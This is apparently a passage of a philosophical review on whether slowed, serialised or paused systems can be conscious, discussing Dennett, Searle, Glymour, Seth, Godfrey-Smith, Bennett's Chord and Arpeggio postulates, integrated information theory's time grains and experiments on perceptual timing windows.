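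Raw computing speed is a weaker obstacle than it was in 1987. Dennett cited an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred thousand times more than the parallel computers of the day. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) reports that the Fugaku supercomputer had reached 415 × 10¹⁵ by June 2020. But the two figures count different kinds of operation, and nobody knows how much of a neuron's inner chemistry a simulation would have to include.

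Dennett's clearest example is a pair of machines running the same program. One is made of beer cans tied together with string and runs about a million times more slowly than the other. Only the fast machine can guide a body through the world. He thought we might therefore call the fast one "literally a mind", but not the slow one.

Dennett thought speed matters relative to a creature's surroundings, not because crossing some critical speed produces a mysterious effect. If the events that mattered to a creature happened a hundred times more slowly, its intelligence could slow a hundredfold "without any loss", though it would be hopeless in our world. The beer cans could in principle guide a body too, if the world around them slowed by a factor of a million. An obstacle that gives a human driver one second to react would then give the cans eleven and a half days. So a slow mind meets Dennett's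 standard as long as its world is slow enough for it to keep up.

Searle answered Dennett in an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, after reviewing Dennett's work there in November 1995. He objected that Dennett assumed whatever behaves as if it had mental states must have them, which the Chinese room was supposed to disprove. He also said that Dennett had mistaken an argument about meaning for one about consciousness. The man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, consciously or unconsciously, however quickly he works.

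The philosopher Clark Glymour, in *Buy and Use Thinking Things Through*, argued that time is part of behaviour. If someone's lips take a year to pucker, that isn't a kiss, and a reply that takes a millennium to arrive isn't conversation. He argued that the man in the Chinese room can't carry out the instructions fast enough to behave like a Chinese speaker, so he is a poor example of a system that behaves correctly without understanding. Selmer Bringsjord and David Ferrucci suggested giving the man a fast computer to tell him what to do. Glymour replied that the computer would then be working out the replies, so the man's ignorance would show nothing about whether the computer understands.

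Glymour's reply to his critics is good, but his examples only show that timing matters relative to the other party. A three-second kiss stretched over a year is about ten million times too slow for us, but it would be ordinary between two people who had both slowed by that factor. A slow reply doesn't always suggest a lack of understanding, either. In the eighteenth century a letter from London to Calcutta could take six months, and nobody concluded from the delay that the people in Calcutta couldn't read English. Glymour could rightly say that the ship caused that delay and that the letter-writer thought at normal speed. But someone waiting in London sees only a late reply, so the relevant difference is no longer in the behaviour.

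### A mind with nothing to keep up with

During vivid dreams, most of a person's muscles are paralysed and little reaches her from the senses. She is still conscious, so a system can be conscious without responding to the world at the right speed, or at all.

A defender of Dennett might reply that the dreamer could still cope if someone woke her, while the beer cans never could. But suppose someone slows a sleeper's whole brain a thousandfold for the length of one dream and restores its speed before morning. If the house caught fire during the dream, she would be far too slow to escape. If there were no fire, it would be odd for her not to feel her dream merely because she couldn't have escaped one. Some functionalists think that consciousness depends partly on what a system would do in other circumstances, but they would still have to explain why those circumstances must unfold at normal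 speed.

Dreams suggest that Dennett and Glymour were writing about intelligence and understanding, not consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, such as achieving goals in many different environments. A mind far too slow to survive in our world could have almost no intelligence by that definition and still be conscious. Dennett left consciousness for another occasion in *Fast Thinking*. His argument would apply to consciousness only if a mind were nothing more than what it does, as Searle accused him of believing. Even then, only relative speed would matter.

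But the dream does have its own timing, because the parts of the sleeping brain have to keep pace with one another even when they don't have to keep up with outside events. Arguments about the internal timing of a process are therefore more likely to show that speed matters to consciousness than arguments about keeping up with the outside world.

### Time as part of the process

Ritchie and Klein argue in *Computing in the nick of time* that timing can be part of a computation. Their example is *Pac-Man* on the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. The console had too little memory to store a whole picture, so its processor had to work out the picture while the television was drawing it. The television drew one line every 63.6 millionths of a second, whether or not the processor was ready. The round dots of the arcade game became rectangles on the Atari because the processor couldn't produce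 anything rounder in time.

Engineers call this a hard deadline, meaning that missing it makes the system fail. A system can survive occasionally missing a firm deadline, although the late result is useless. After a soft deadline, the result gradually loses value. Speed alone isn't enough, because the Atari could also change the picture too early. Ritchie and Klein expect the objection that the machine's price or appearance could equally count as part of the computation. They reply that an ugly, expensive adding machine still adds correctly, whereas an Atari that keeps missing its deadlines doesn't play *Pac-Man*. Their account also helps against the claim that a rock or a hot iron bar computes everything, because a rock can't land an aeroplane, whatever code an observer applies to it.

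Ritchie and Klein's argument doesn't rule out a slow mind if everything it interacts with slows equally, even though they describe real-time computing as sensitive to absolute time. The Atari's deadline comes from the television, so slowing only the processor by half ruins the picture. If the television and the player slow by half too, every deadline moves with them and the game plays normally. Pausing works the same way. If only the processor stops for a tenth of a second, the television draws more than 1,500 lines without it, but if everything stops together, nothing goes wrong.

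Ritchie and Klein's argument excludes any copy, whether slow, serial or paused, that falls behind something it has to work with. It doesn't exclude serialisation itself, since the Atari's processor did one thing at a time and still met its deadlines. The clerk with his ledger would fail if he had to control a living body, but not if he were simulating the body in the ledger too. Ritchie and Klein are also writing about computation and cognition rather than consciousness, so even a missed deadline would only show that the system had done its job badly.

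Seth's argument bears more directly on consciousness. He points out that only the order of steps matters for a Turing machine, while a brain's activity also changes continuously over time. If consciousness depends on fine timing relations between neurons, or on electric fields that vary smoothly, a computer could go through the correct steps in the correct order, and even simulate the brain's activity, without being conscious.

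It's easy to read this as an argument against slow minds, but a uniformly slowed brain keeps its dynamics. Many models of a changing system, with its inputs counted as part of it, have the form

dx/dt = f(x)

where x is the state of the system and f(x) is the rate at which that state changes. Slowing everything by a factor k gives

dx/dt = f(x)/k

The slowed system passes smoothly through the same states but takes k times as long. Seth's point about order and dynamics does count against a serialised copy, which updates its parts one at a time instead of simultaneously. It is also a reason to deny that anything is conscious during a pause, when there are no dynamics, but it leaves open whether the experience would continue afterwards.

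Seth also believes that consciousness depends on being alive. Living cells constantly rebuild and protect themselves, and he cites evidence that neurons fire some of their pulses to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. As with the charge that leaks from a neuron, slowing the pulses would cause problems only if the chemicals still built up at their usual rate. A brain slowed in every respect would still be alive. On this view, the clerk's ledger wouldn't be conscious however fast he wrote, because it isn't alive.

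### Oscillations and milliseconds

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that a system in different hardware could never do exactly what a brain does. Even if it did everything else correctly, some event would take a millisecond longer, or two events would be slightly less synchronized. He thinks functional similarity comes in degrees, and he counts how long a process takes and whether its parts happen at the same time as functional facts. He quotes Block's related point that some of the ways neurons affect one another may be impossible to simulate in real time in a small space.

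Godfrey-Smith suspects that consciousness depends on rhythmic electrical activity that spreads across large parts of the brain, together with the signals that pass from cell to cell. Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies. When researchers moved a shape across a fly's view, oscillations of 20 to 30 cycles a second in the fly's brain grew or shrank depending on whether the shape was linked with reward. In a sleep-like state, these oscillations became much weaker, but a slower wave didn't.

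In another experiment, flies saw a large and a small object flickering at different rates. Flies normally attend to the larger object, and their brain activity matched its flicker. The researchers then linked the smaller object with reward by using light to switch on a reward circuit in the flies' brains. Afterwards the flies attended to the smaller object more often, and the faster oscillations synchronized with its flicker. These experiments connect the oscillations with attention, but they can't show that the flies were conscious of anything.

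If a brain slowed a millionfold, an oscillation of 25 cycles a second would take about eleven hours per cycle. If the oscillation's function is to stay in step with an attended object or with other parts of the brain, it could still do so, provided they had slowed too. It would fail only if the number of cycles per second mattered in itself, which Godfrey-Smith doesn't argue. His view excludes present-day computers because running a program that describes an oscillation doesn't produce one across the machine. It excludes the clerk's ledger for the same reason, and a paused brain because nothing in it oscillates.

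He does say that if a process underlying an experience goes on for another millisecond, that makes a difference to the experience, which could count against uniform slowing. This is plausible when the rest of the brain keeps its normal speed, because the process then lasts longer relative to everything around it. When the whole brain slows down, it isn't clear that anything extra is felt. Counting total duration as a functional fact makes the slowed brain less similar to the original in one respect, but someone who denies that it is conscious would still have to explain why that difference is the important one.

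It is also uncertain how much these rhythms matter to experience. Godfrey-Smith reports Block's objection that if large-scale brain rhythms are so important, it is unclear why flickering electric lights don't obviously affect consciousness. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he adds that, on his kind of view, two systems that do exactly the same things, inside and out, can't differ in whether they are conscious. He argues that what a system does depends on what it is made of. A slowed brain has the same make-up and goes through the same changes, so his reason for rejecting ordinary computers as conscious doesn't apply to it.

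### A fixed delay and a growing one

Computational complexity theory is the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets larger. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson claimed only that it clarifies philosophical problems, not that it makes them go away. The theory helps to separate two ways a system can be slow. It may be slower than another system by a fixed factor, or it may fall further behind as the problem gets larger.

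Suppose three machines tackle a problem of size n. The first takes n² steps at a millionth of a second each. The second uses the same method but takes one second per step. The third runs each step as fast as the first but uses a worse method, which needs 2ⁿ steps.

| Size of problem | Good method, fast steps | Good method, slow steps | Bad method, fast steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
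| 20 | 0.0004 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 1 second |
| 40 | 0.0016 seconds | 27 minutes | 13 days |
| 80 | 0.0064 seconds | 1 hour 47 minutes | 38 billion years |

The machine with slow steps is always a million times slower than the fast one, so in a world that had also slowed a millionfold, it would keep up with everything the fast machine can keep up with in ours. The machine with the bad method is about ten times slower than the fast machine on the smallest problem and about 2 × 10²⁰ times slower on the largest, so no fixed slowing of the world would compensate for its method. Dennett's remark that an intelligence could slow down with its surroundings therefore applies to slow steps but not to a bad method.

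A uniformly slowed brain goes through the same steps as the original, so it belongs with the machine that has slow steps, and complexity gives no reason to doubt that it is conscious. The clerk's case is less simple because, if he updates one neuron at a time, doubling the number of neurons roughly doubles his delay relative to the brain. But his delay grows much less steeply than the bad method's, and for any one brain it is a fixed factor, which a sufficiently slow world could make up for. The loss of overlap is still the better objection to his ledger.

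Complexity is a bigger problem for the Chinese room if the man looks up his replies in a table. Šekrst and Skansi cite the computer scientist Ian Parberry, who objected that such a table would grow exponentially with the length of the questions. With 3,000 Chinese characters, there are about 3 × 10⁸³ possible strings of 24 characters, mostly nonsense, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. If the entries were in order, the man could still find the right one in fewer than 300 steps by repeatedly halving the range, so the problem is the table's size rather than the time needed to use it. A program that produces its answers by reasoning can be vastly smaller. Someone who denies that the table understands Chinese is therefore objecting to its method, and could still accept that a slower version of a brain has a mind.

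Šekrst and Skansi nevertheless think that efficient computation, in which the number of steps doesn't grow exponentially, may be necessary for a mind to handle certain problems. They also say that a slow, inefficient computation could still be conscious. Ritchie and Klein add that complexity theory counts steps and doesn't specify when each step has to happen. An efficient method would therefore still be efficient at one step a century.

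## Formal theories of how long and how large one conscious moment can be

Counting the steps of a process doesn't show whether any of them happen together, and the best objection to the clerk's ledger is that none of its steps do. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2026) made this objection precise in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, and in a later paper he used it to calculate how large a single mind could be. Integrated information theory instead uses the length of time step at which a system's parts affect one another most strongly as a whole. Each approach can rule out some slow systems, though neither sets a minimum speed for consciousness.

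### Each at some time, or all at one time

Suppose someone looks at a red ball while feeling hungry. Bennett would treat redness, roundness and hunger as ingredients of one conscious moment. Each ingredient is a physical condition, such as a certain group of neurons firing, that a brain either meets or doesn't at a given instant. He represents each ingredient as the set of all complete physical states in which its condition holds. The whole experience corresponds to the states that belong to all of these sets.

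He writes θ for the length of the integration window. Ingredients can be present in a window in two ways:

- **Occurrence:** for every ingredient, there is some instant in the window at which it holds.
- **Co-instantiation:** there is some instant in the window at which every ingredient holds.

Every member of a family may eat at the kitchen table at some time during the week without the whole family ever eating together.

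Bennett uses a system with three possible states, a, b and c, to prove that occurrence is a weaker condition than co-instantiation. Ingredient p holds in a and c, and ingredient q holds in b and c, so the two are compatible. If the window covers two instants, and the system is in a at the first and b at the second, then p and q both occur within the window. But they never hold together, because the system is never in c. Ingredients can therefore all occur without being co-instantiated, which Bennett calls the Temporal Gap. They can't be co-instantiated without occurring, because ingredients that all hold at one instant have each held at some instant.

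The gap closes if each ingredient, once it holds, continues to hold until the window ends, because they will then all hold together as soon as the last one appears. Similarly, if each family member sat down at the kitchen table at some point during the week and stayed until Sunday night, the whole family would be together once the last person arrived.

The proof is sound, but as Bennett acknowledges, it doesn't establish which condition consciousness requires. He names the two possibilities after ways of playing notes, together in a chord or one after another in an arpeggio. According to Chord, a system has a unified experience only if all the ingredients hold at one instant in the window. According to Arpeggio, each ingredient has to hold at some time in the window, but they need not overlap. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Bennett called the two postulates StrongSync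 and WeakSync.

The choice between Chord and Arpeggio matters most for serialised copies. Bennett defines a system's concurrency capacity as the largest number of its parts that can be active at the same instant. Under Chord, a system can never have an experience that needs more parts active together than its capacity allows, however long the window is. The clerk has a capacity of one. A longer window gives him time to process every neuron, which is enough for Arpeggio but not for Chord.

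Bennett adopts Chord as a working hypothesis, partly because some experiments link conscious perception with synchrony between distant brain areas. He concedes that real computers aren't perfectly sequential at the physical level, so someone has to choose the scale at which to count the active parts.

### How a time limit becomes a size limit

Bennett (2026) added a second requirement to Chord in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, a preprint that is not peer-reviewed. The ingredients must also influence one another, in both directions, within the window. Two distant neurons might be in the right states at the same instant by coincidence, and he sees no reason why a coincidence should unite them in one experience.

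Because signals take time to travel, this requirement limits how far apart the parts can be. The derivation has four steps.

1. If two sites have to exchange influence, a signal must be able to go from one to the other and back within θ.
2. At least one leg of that round trip must therefore take no longer than θ/2.
3. If no signal travels faster than v, the two sites are at most vθ/2 apart.
4. If a message can get between any two sites in at most h such hops, the farthest two sites are at most h × vθ/2 apart.

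Writing D for the distance between the farthest two sites, and κ for h/2, we get

D ≤ κvθ

If every site exchanges signals with a central hub, a message needs two hops from one outlying site to another, so κ is 1. If every site exchanges signals directly with every other, one hop is enough and κ is ½. In Bennett's example, the window is 20 milliseconds and signals travel at 10 metres a second. The system can then be at most 0.2 metres across with a hub, or 0.1 metres with direct exchange. A human brain is about 0.15 metres across, so with these figures it would need the hub.

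The limit is looser than it looks, because κ grows with the number of hops. In a row of 1,001 sites, each exchanging signals only with its neighbours, a message needs 1,000 hops to get from one end to the other, so κ is 500. With the same window and signal speed, the row could be 100 metres long. Each pair of neighbours would finish its exchange within 20 milliseconds, but a signal would take at least ten seconds to travel the length of the row. So the formula limits the size of a mind only if we also limit the number of hops. Bennett requires that the necessary exchanges take place, and leaves each theory of consciousness to specify which ones are necessary.

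### How long the window can be

Bennett argues that some mechanism in the system, such as loops of signals between brain areas, sets the length of the window. On this view, we can't make a system of any size fit just by choosing a longer window, and anyone who proposes a long one has to identify a mechanism that works that slowly.

He also derives limits at both ends. Rearranging the size formula gives the shortest window that allows the required exchanges, D/(κv). The longest depends on persistence time, which is how long an ingredient stays in place before it changes. If persistence is what brings the ingredients together, the window can't be longer than the shortest persistence time among them, which Bennett writes as τ. So

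D/(κv) ≤ θ ≤ τ

For a human brain, he assumes a signal speed of 10 metres a second and a persistence time of about 50 milliseconds. With a hub, the window must then last between 15 and 50 milliseconds. If the lower limit is greater than the upper limit, the system can't have that conscious moment. The upper limit doesn't apply to every Chord moment, however, because ingredients that came and went might still happen to overlap for an instant.

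Bennett tested the size formula in a simple computer model with between 10 and 80 sites arranged in a circle, which sent messages with small random delays. A moment counted as a success only if every required exchange finished within the window. As the circle grew, the chance of success fell, reaching half when the diameter was 0.86 to 1.00 times vθ with a hub, and 0.41 to 0.50 times vθ with direct exchange. The formula predicts 1 and ½, so it still holds approximately when there are small delays. The model can't show that consciousness requires two-way exchange, because Bennett built that requirement into it.

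He also used published measurements of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, from 15 primates of 14 species. The heaviest brain weighed 148 times as much as the lightest, but signals took only a little over three times as long to cross it. Any conscious moment that needs both halves of the brain must last at least as long as a signal takes to cross between them.

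In four of the fifteen animals, a signal in a fibre of median thickness took more than 25 milliseconds to cross from one half of the brain to the other. A round trip would take more than 50 milliseconds, which is longer than Bennett's figure for how long the ingredients last in a human brain. This doesn't contradict Chord, because the size formula concerns the fastest signals, and the thickest fibres are much faster than the median. But it suggests that a large brain has little time to spare. A defender of Chord would still need to establish whether the two halves have to exchange signals within each conscious moment, which the data don't show.

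### Ant colonies, crowds and data centres

Ants pass on information by walking about, touching one another and leaving chemical trails, so Bennett puts the speed of a colony's signals at about a centimetre a second. In a colony ten metres across, an exchange through a hub would take at least 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the ingredients are states of individual ants' neurons, which last for milliseconds, no window can be both long enough for the exchange and short enough for the ingredients. Bennett gives the colony's diameter as about a thousand times vθ, the distance a signal travels within the window, but by his own figures it is about a million times vθ for a window of one millisecond.

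The colony passes the size test as a slow mind if its ingredients are slower, such as the strength of its trails or the share of ants doing each job. Bennett estimates that these last about 10,000 seconds, so a conscious moment of the colony could last from 17 minutes to 2 hours 47 minutes. But he thinks such collective properties don't belong to a single physical state in the way a pattern of firing neurons does, and that enough of them might not be active together. The abstract lists ant colonies as ruled out, though the paper's argument rules them out only for fast ingredients.

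His doubt about collective properties is hard to reconcile with his own definitions. He defines an ingredient as any set of complete physical states, and "at least 40 per cent of the ants are outside the nest" picks out such a set, because at any instant it is either true or false. To exclude this set, he would need a further rule about which sets count as ingredients.

Bennett concludes that a human population isn't a single conscious entity either. A turn in a conversation takes hundreds of milliseconds or several seconds, which is far too slow for a window of tens of milliseconds. Even with a window of about a second, he thinks only a few people close together could complete the exchange in time. But he included slower ingredients for the colony and doesn't include any for the population, such as a law or a price that stays the same for months. So his conclusion applies to a crowd whose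 conscious moments are about as short as its members', but not to a nation whose conscious moments last for weeks.

A language model running in a data centre easily passes the size test, since the building may be only 100 metres across and a round trip between machines takes microseconds. Bennett objects that only a fraction of the model's numbers are updating in any one clock cycle, so the ingredients of a conscious moment may never all be present at the same time. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same distinction to the ingredients of an agent's identity, which may all be available at a single step or only appear at different steps within a window. If Bennett is right, changing the clock speed wouldn't help, because the same fraction would be updating in each cycle.

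Arpeggio would allow all three of these systems to be conscious, and Bennett thinks that without other restrictions it would also allow rivers, weather systems, galaxies and old rocks to be. He considers this a reason to prefer Chord. However, his wider account of the mind, Stack Theory, requires a conscious system to distinguish the effects of its own actions from other events, and he says that a river or a rock can't do this. So someone could accept both Arpeggio and this requirement and still deny that rocks are conscious.

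### Minds the size of a planet or a galaxy

The table gives the shortest window that satisfies the size formula for each of four systems. The values for the brain and the colony use Bennett's signal speeds, and those for the Earth and the Milky Way are based on signals travelling in a straight line at the speed of light.

| System | Diameter | Shortest window with a hub | Shortest window with direct exchange |
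|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.15 metres | 15 milliseconds | 30 milliseconds |
| Ant colony | 10 metres | about 17 minutes | about 33 minutes |
| Earth | 12,742 kilometres | about 43 milliseconds | about 85 milliseconds |
| Milky Way | about 100,000 light years | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years |

A mind the size of the Earth wouldn't have to be slow. In *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, Sendall (2025) examined theories on which a signal must be able to make a round trip between any two essential parts of a mind within the window of one conscious moment. For windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds, he found a maximum size of roughly 10⁷ to 10⁸ metres, which he called far larger than any terrestrial system. That is an exaggeration at the lower end, because light would take 85 of the 100 milliseconds to make a round trip through the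 Earth. In practice, signals would have to go round the planet through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a round trip between opposite sides would take about 200 milliseconds, plus any processing time.

A galactic mind would have to be extremely slow. With a hub and a window of 100,000 years, it could fit only about 138,000 successive conscious moments into the whole history of the universe. A human being whose moments last 0.1 seconds has that many in less than four hours. The galaxy would also need ingredients that last at least 100,000 years. Some of its features do, such as the arrangement of its stars, but they aren't necessarily part of an experience.

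### What uniform slowing does to the range

Bennett doesn't discuss uniform slowing, but its effect follows from his inequality. Slow every part of a system by a factor k. Its diameter D stays the same, and so does κ, because the same parts still exchange signals. The signal speed falls from v to v/k, and the persistence time rises from τ to kτ. The range becomes

kD/(κv) ≤ θ ≤ kτ

Slowing a system by a factor of k multiplies both ends of its range by k, so the slowed system has room for a window if and only if the original did. If all the ingredients of the original held at once one second after the start, those of the copy will hold at once k seconds after the start. The same number of parts will be active together, so the concurrency capacity won't change. A brain with a range of 15 to 50 milliseconds, slowed a millionfold, has a range of about 4 to 14 hours. Chord therefore excludes minds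 whose ingredients are spread out over time, but it doesn't exclude minds for being slow.

This derivation assumes that the window can stretch. It would fail if every conscious moment had a maximum length in seconds, as Ramezani proposed, but Chord implies no such maximum. On Bennett's view, the mechanism that binds the ingredients sets the window, and in a uniformly slowed brain this mechanism slows too.

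If only the signals slow, however, and the ingredients still last for 50 milliseconds, a slowdown of more than a factor of about 3.3 makes the minimum window length exceed the maximum, so no window is possible. Under Chord, Suber's knob would then end that kind of experience, for much the same reason that it would stop the neurons from firing.

Bennett's earlier paper supports the idea that seconds don't matter. In it, time is a count of physical changes, so no time passes if nothing changes. It also includes a proof that any number of physical changes can happen between one change and the next at the higher level where we describe the experience.

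This helps a little with Shiller's thousand-year pause. If a machine stops at an instant when all the ingredients hold, they will keep holding during the pause, but the exchange of signals will stop. If we measure the window by a wall clock, it will close long before the exchange can finish, but if we count only changes in the machine, the pause takes up none of the window. We can't use Chord to choose between these measures, because a clock elsewhere in the universe keeps changing while the machine is stopped.

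### Do the ingredients have to overlap?

One objection to Chord is that an experience can present things as simultaneous even if the processes behind it are not. A reporter can take three seconds to say that two bombs exploded at the same instant. In 1992 Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne similarly distinguished when the brain represents an event from when it represents the event as happening. If they were right, the feeling that redness, roundness and hunger are all present at once doesn't show that their physical ingredients overlap in time.

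Bennett's best reply is that the parts of an experience must affect one another, since otherwise they would be a mere list. But one event can affect another without overlapping it in time. When one neuron makes another fire, its own pulse may be over before the other's begins, and all signals take time to travel. Someone could therefore require two-way exchange without requiring co-instantiation. This position would be stricter than Arpeggio, because it would exclude coincidences of unconnected events, but it would allow some systems that do one thing at a time to be conscious. The evidence from synchrony doesn't clearly count against it, because synchrony may be how human brains manage the exchange.

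Very large minds create a problem of their own. According to relativity, observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same instant. Two observers passing each other at 300 kilometres a second, a typical speed for stars, would disagree by about 100 years about events on opposite sides of the Milky Way. Whether a galaxy's ingredients all hold at one instant might therefore depend on the observer, unless they last for much longer than a century. The requirement of two-way exchange avoids this problem because a single clock can time a round trip, which starts and ends in the same place.

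It is also unclear what counts as an ingredient. Suppose two neurons fire five milliseconds apart, in pulses that last one millisecond each, and each pulse leaves a charge in a third neuron that takes 15 milliseconds to leak away. The pulses never overlap, but the charges overlap for about ten milliseconds. The same brain activity therefore has a Temporal Gap if the ingredients are the pulses, but not if they are the charges.

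Bennett acknowledges that we can usually break the same experience down into physical ingredients in more than one way. He considers this acceptable because each breakdown holds in exactly the same physical states. This defence works for Chord but not for Arpeggio. In the three-state example, we could replace p and q with a single ingredient that holds only in state c. Co-instantiation still fails, since the system never enters c. But occurrence now fails too, although it succeeded with p and q as separate ingredients. Arpeggio's answer therefore depends on how we divide up the experience, which is another reason to prefer Chord.

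The defence doesn't help with the pulses and the charges, because they hold in different physical states, and somebody has to find out which the experience depends on. The same question arises for the clerk's ledger, which fails the co-instantiation test if the ingredients are acts of updating but could pass if they are the figures on the page. Bennett's verdict on data centres also depends on treating activity, rather than stored numbers, as the ingredients, because a computer's memory can hold billions of numbers at once.

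Bennett proposes a way to test Chord. Researchers would record brain activity in fine detail and look for windows in which every ingredient occurred but never all at the same time. If people's reports or some other marker indicated that they still had a unified experience in those windows, Chord would be wrong for that marker. The researchers would need to know the ingredients beforehand and have a marker they trusted. Nobody has such a marker for an ant colony or a galaxy.

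### How integrated information theory chooses a time step

Integrated information theory has a rule for choosing the parts and the time step of a conscious system. Researchers using the theory describe a system as a set of units, each in one of several states, and list the probability that each state of the whole will lead to each other state one step later. From these probabilities they calculate how strongly the present state constrains the state just before and the state just after. They then calculate how much of this constraint would be lost if they cut the system into separate parts at its weakest point. This loss is the system's integrated information, φ, which the theory takes as a measure of consciousness.

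The value of φ depends on the time grain, which is the length of each step. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives the example of neurons, which we could describe in steps of minutes, seconds, milliseconds or microseconds. According to the theory's exclusion postulate, a conscious system has one definite grain, the one with the highest φ.

A single on-off unit is enough to show how this works. Suppose that in each millisecond the unit has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its present state and a 5 per cent chance of switching. After n milliseconds, the probability q that it is in the same state as at the start is ½(1 + 0.9ⁿ). Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, give formulas for two quantities, which for this unit reduce to

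specification = q log₂(2q)

differentiation = −log₂ q

Specification measures how strongly the unit's state picks out a particular state before or after it, and differentiation measures how far other states remain possible. A single unit has no parts to separate, so its φ is the smaller of these two values. The table below applies these formulas at four time grains.

| Length of step | Chance of being in the same state | Specification | Differentiation | φ |
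|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 95% | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3 milliseconds | 86% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 7 milliseconds | 74% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 15 milliseconds | 60% | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

Among whole numbers of milliseconds, seven gives the highest φ. Over one millisecond the unit almost never changes, so it has hardly any alternatives. Over 15 milliseconds, chance leaves almost no link between one state and the next. This calculation omits the theory's other conditions on what can count as a unit, but it shows how a system's best time grain can be neither the shortest nor the longest.

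The best grain also depends heavily on the formula. Earlier versions of the theory left out differentiation, and on specification alone the shortest step would be best. *Intrinsic units*, which still leaves differentiation out, finds that a single unit can never have its highest φ at a longer step, because the effects of chance build up from one step to the next. Adding differentiation therefore moves the best grain for this unit from one millisecond to seven.

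Larger systems can also have their highest φ at a coarser grain. In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) grouped the elements of small systems, over one or more time steps, and found that the groups could have more integrated information than the elements themselves. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022) looked for the same effect in fruit flies in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*.

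### Why slowing doesn't change φ

The formulas contain probabilities but no units of time. If the on-off unit had a 5 per cent chance of switching each year instead of each millisecond, only the units in the table's first column would change. The best step would be seven years, and φ would still be 0.42.

The same goes for any uniformly slowed system. If a brain slows by a factor k, its table of probabilities for steps k times as long is identical to the original brain's table. Every possible grain, stretched by k, therefore keeps its φ, and the best grain is the original one stretched by k. A brain with a best grain of ten milliseconds, slowed a millionfold, would have a best grain of 2 hours 47 minutes and the same amount of integrated information in each state. This argument doesn't cover a serialised copy, because its parts affect one another in a different order and through different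 connections, which changes the table.

Shiller's machine, which ticks once every thousand years, is a harder case. Between ticks each unit is certain to keep its state, so its differentiation is zero, and so is φ. At a grain as long as the tick, φ might be higher, and the length of the tick wouldn't reduce it. But under the formulas of Mayner and colleagues, a perfectly deterministic system has a φ of zero at every grain. If the machine's program is perfectly deterministic, its φ will be zero however fast it ticks, unless randomness enters from elsewhere, such as its surroundings.

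### Slow collectives with fast members

The exclusion postulate also applies to overlapping systems, so when one candidate contains another, only the one with the higher φ can be conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each citizen's brain has a φ of 50 at its best grain of ten milliseconds, while the nation has a φ of 5 at its best grain of a week. Under the postulate, the brains would be conscious and the nation would not.

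The rule compares φ regardless of speed, so the nation doesn't lose merely because a week is longer than ten milliseconds. If everything slowed down by the same factor, neither φ value would change. But slow communication is one reason a collective might have a low φ. A brain passes through a vast number of states in the time it takes a remark to reach another person and get an answer, so one citizen's exact brain state on Monday may be of very little use for predicting another's a week later.

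The exclusion rule also implies that if better communication raised the nation's φ from 5 to 51, the nation would become conscious and its citizens would all stop being conscious, though they might go on talking as before. Anyone who finds this incredible has a reason to reject the rule, even if they accept φ as a measure. Without the rule, a slow collective and its fast members could both be conscious. Bennett's approach allows for this, because his argument against a conscious colony leaves open whether each ant is conscious.

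In practice, nobody can calculate φ for a nation or even a whole brain. The number of possible states doubles with each additional on-off unit, so a system of 300 units has more states than the observable universe has atoms.

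## Experiments on the timing of nervous systems

Experimenters can measure how close together two events must be before a person experiences them as one. One way is to speed up a flickering light until it looks steady. For most people this happens at around 65 flashes a second, or one every 15 milliseconds. People can hear shorter gaps than this, since Exner's listeners could distinguish clicks only two milliseconds apart.

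### Stimuli that change how earlier ones look

In masking experiments, a second stimulus hides a first one. In one version, a disc appears briefly, followed by a ring that fits around it without touching. If the two appear at the same time, people see the disc easily. According to *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception*, this kind of masking is strongest when the second shape follows the first by about 20 to 80 milliseconds, and weak when the gap exceeds 150 milliseconds. So a ring that appears after the disc has gone can still stop people from seeing the disc.

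Michael Herzog's laboratory in Lausanne has found that viewers combine visual details shown almost half a second apart. A vertical line appears in the centre of a screen, followed by pairs of lines further and further out on either side. Viewers see two streams of lines moving apart, but the later lines mask the central one. If the lower half of the central line is shifted slightly to the right, viewers see the same shift in the later lines, although those lines are straight. If one of the later lines is also shifted, the two shifts cancel out when they go in opposite directions and reinforce each other when they go the same way. Viewers can't report the shifts separately.

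Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, found that shifts could merge in this way when they were up to 450 milliseconds apart, depending on the viewer. They also found that merging happens within separate windows, and that the first opens when the display starts. If a viewer's first window closed at 450 milliseconds, shifts at 10 and 440 milliseconds would merge, but shifts at 440 and 460 milliseconds would not, although they are much closer together.

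A window of unconscious processing is hard to disrupt once it has started. In *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024) showed viewers other objects, such as a ring, while the lines were moving, and the shifts still merged.

| What people experience | Time between the events |
|---|---|
| Two clicks sound separate | 2 milliseconds or more |
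| A flickering light looks steady | about 15 milliseconds or less |
| A later shape hides an earlier one | mostly 20 to 80 milliseconds |
| Shifts in a stream of lines merge | up to 450 milliseconds |

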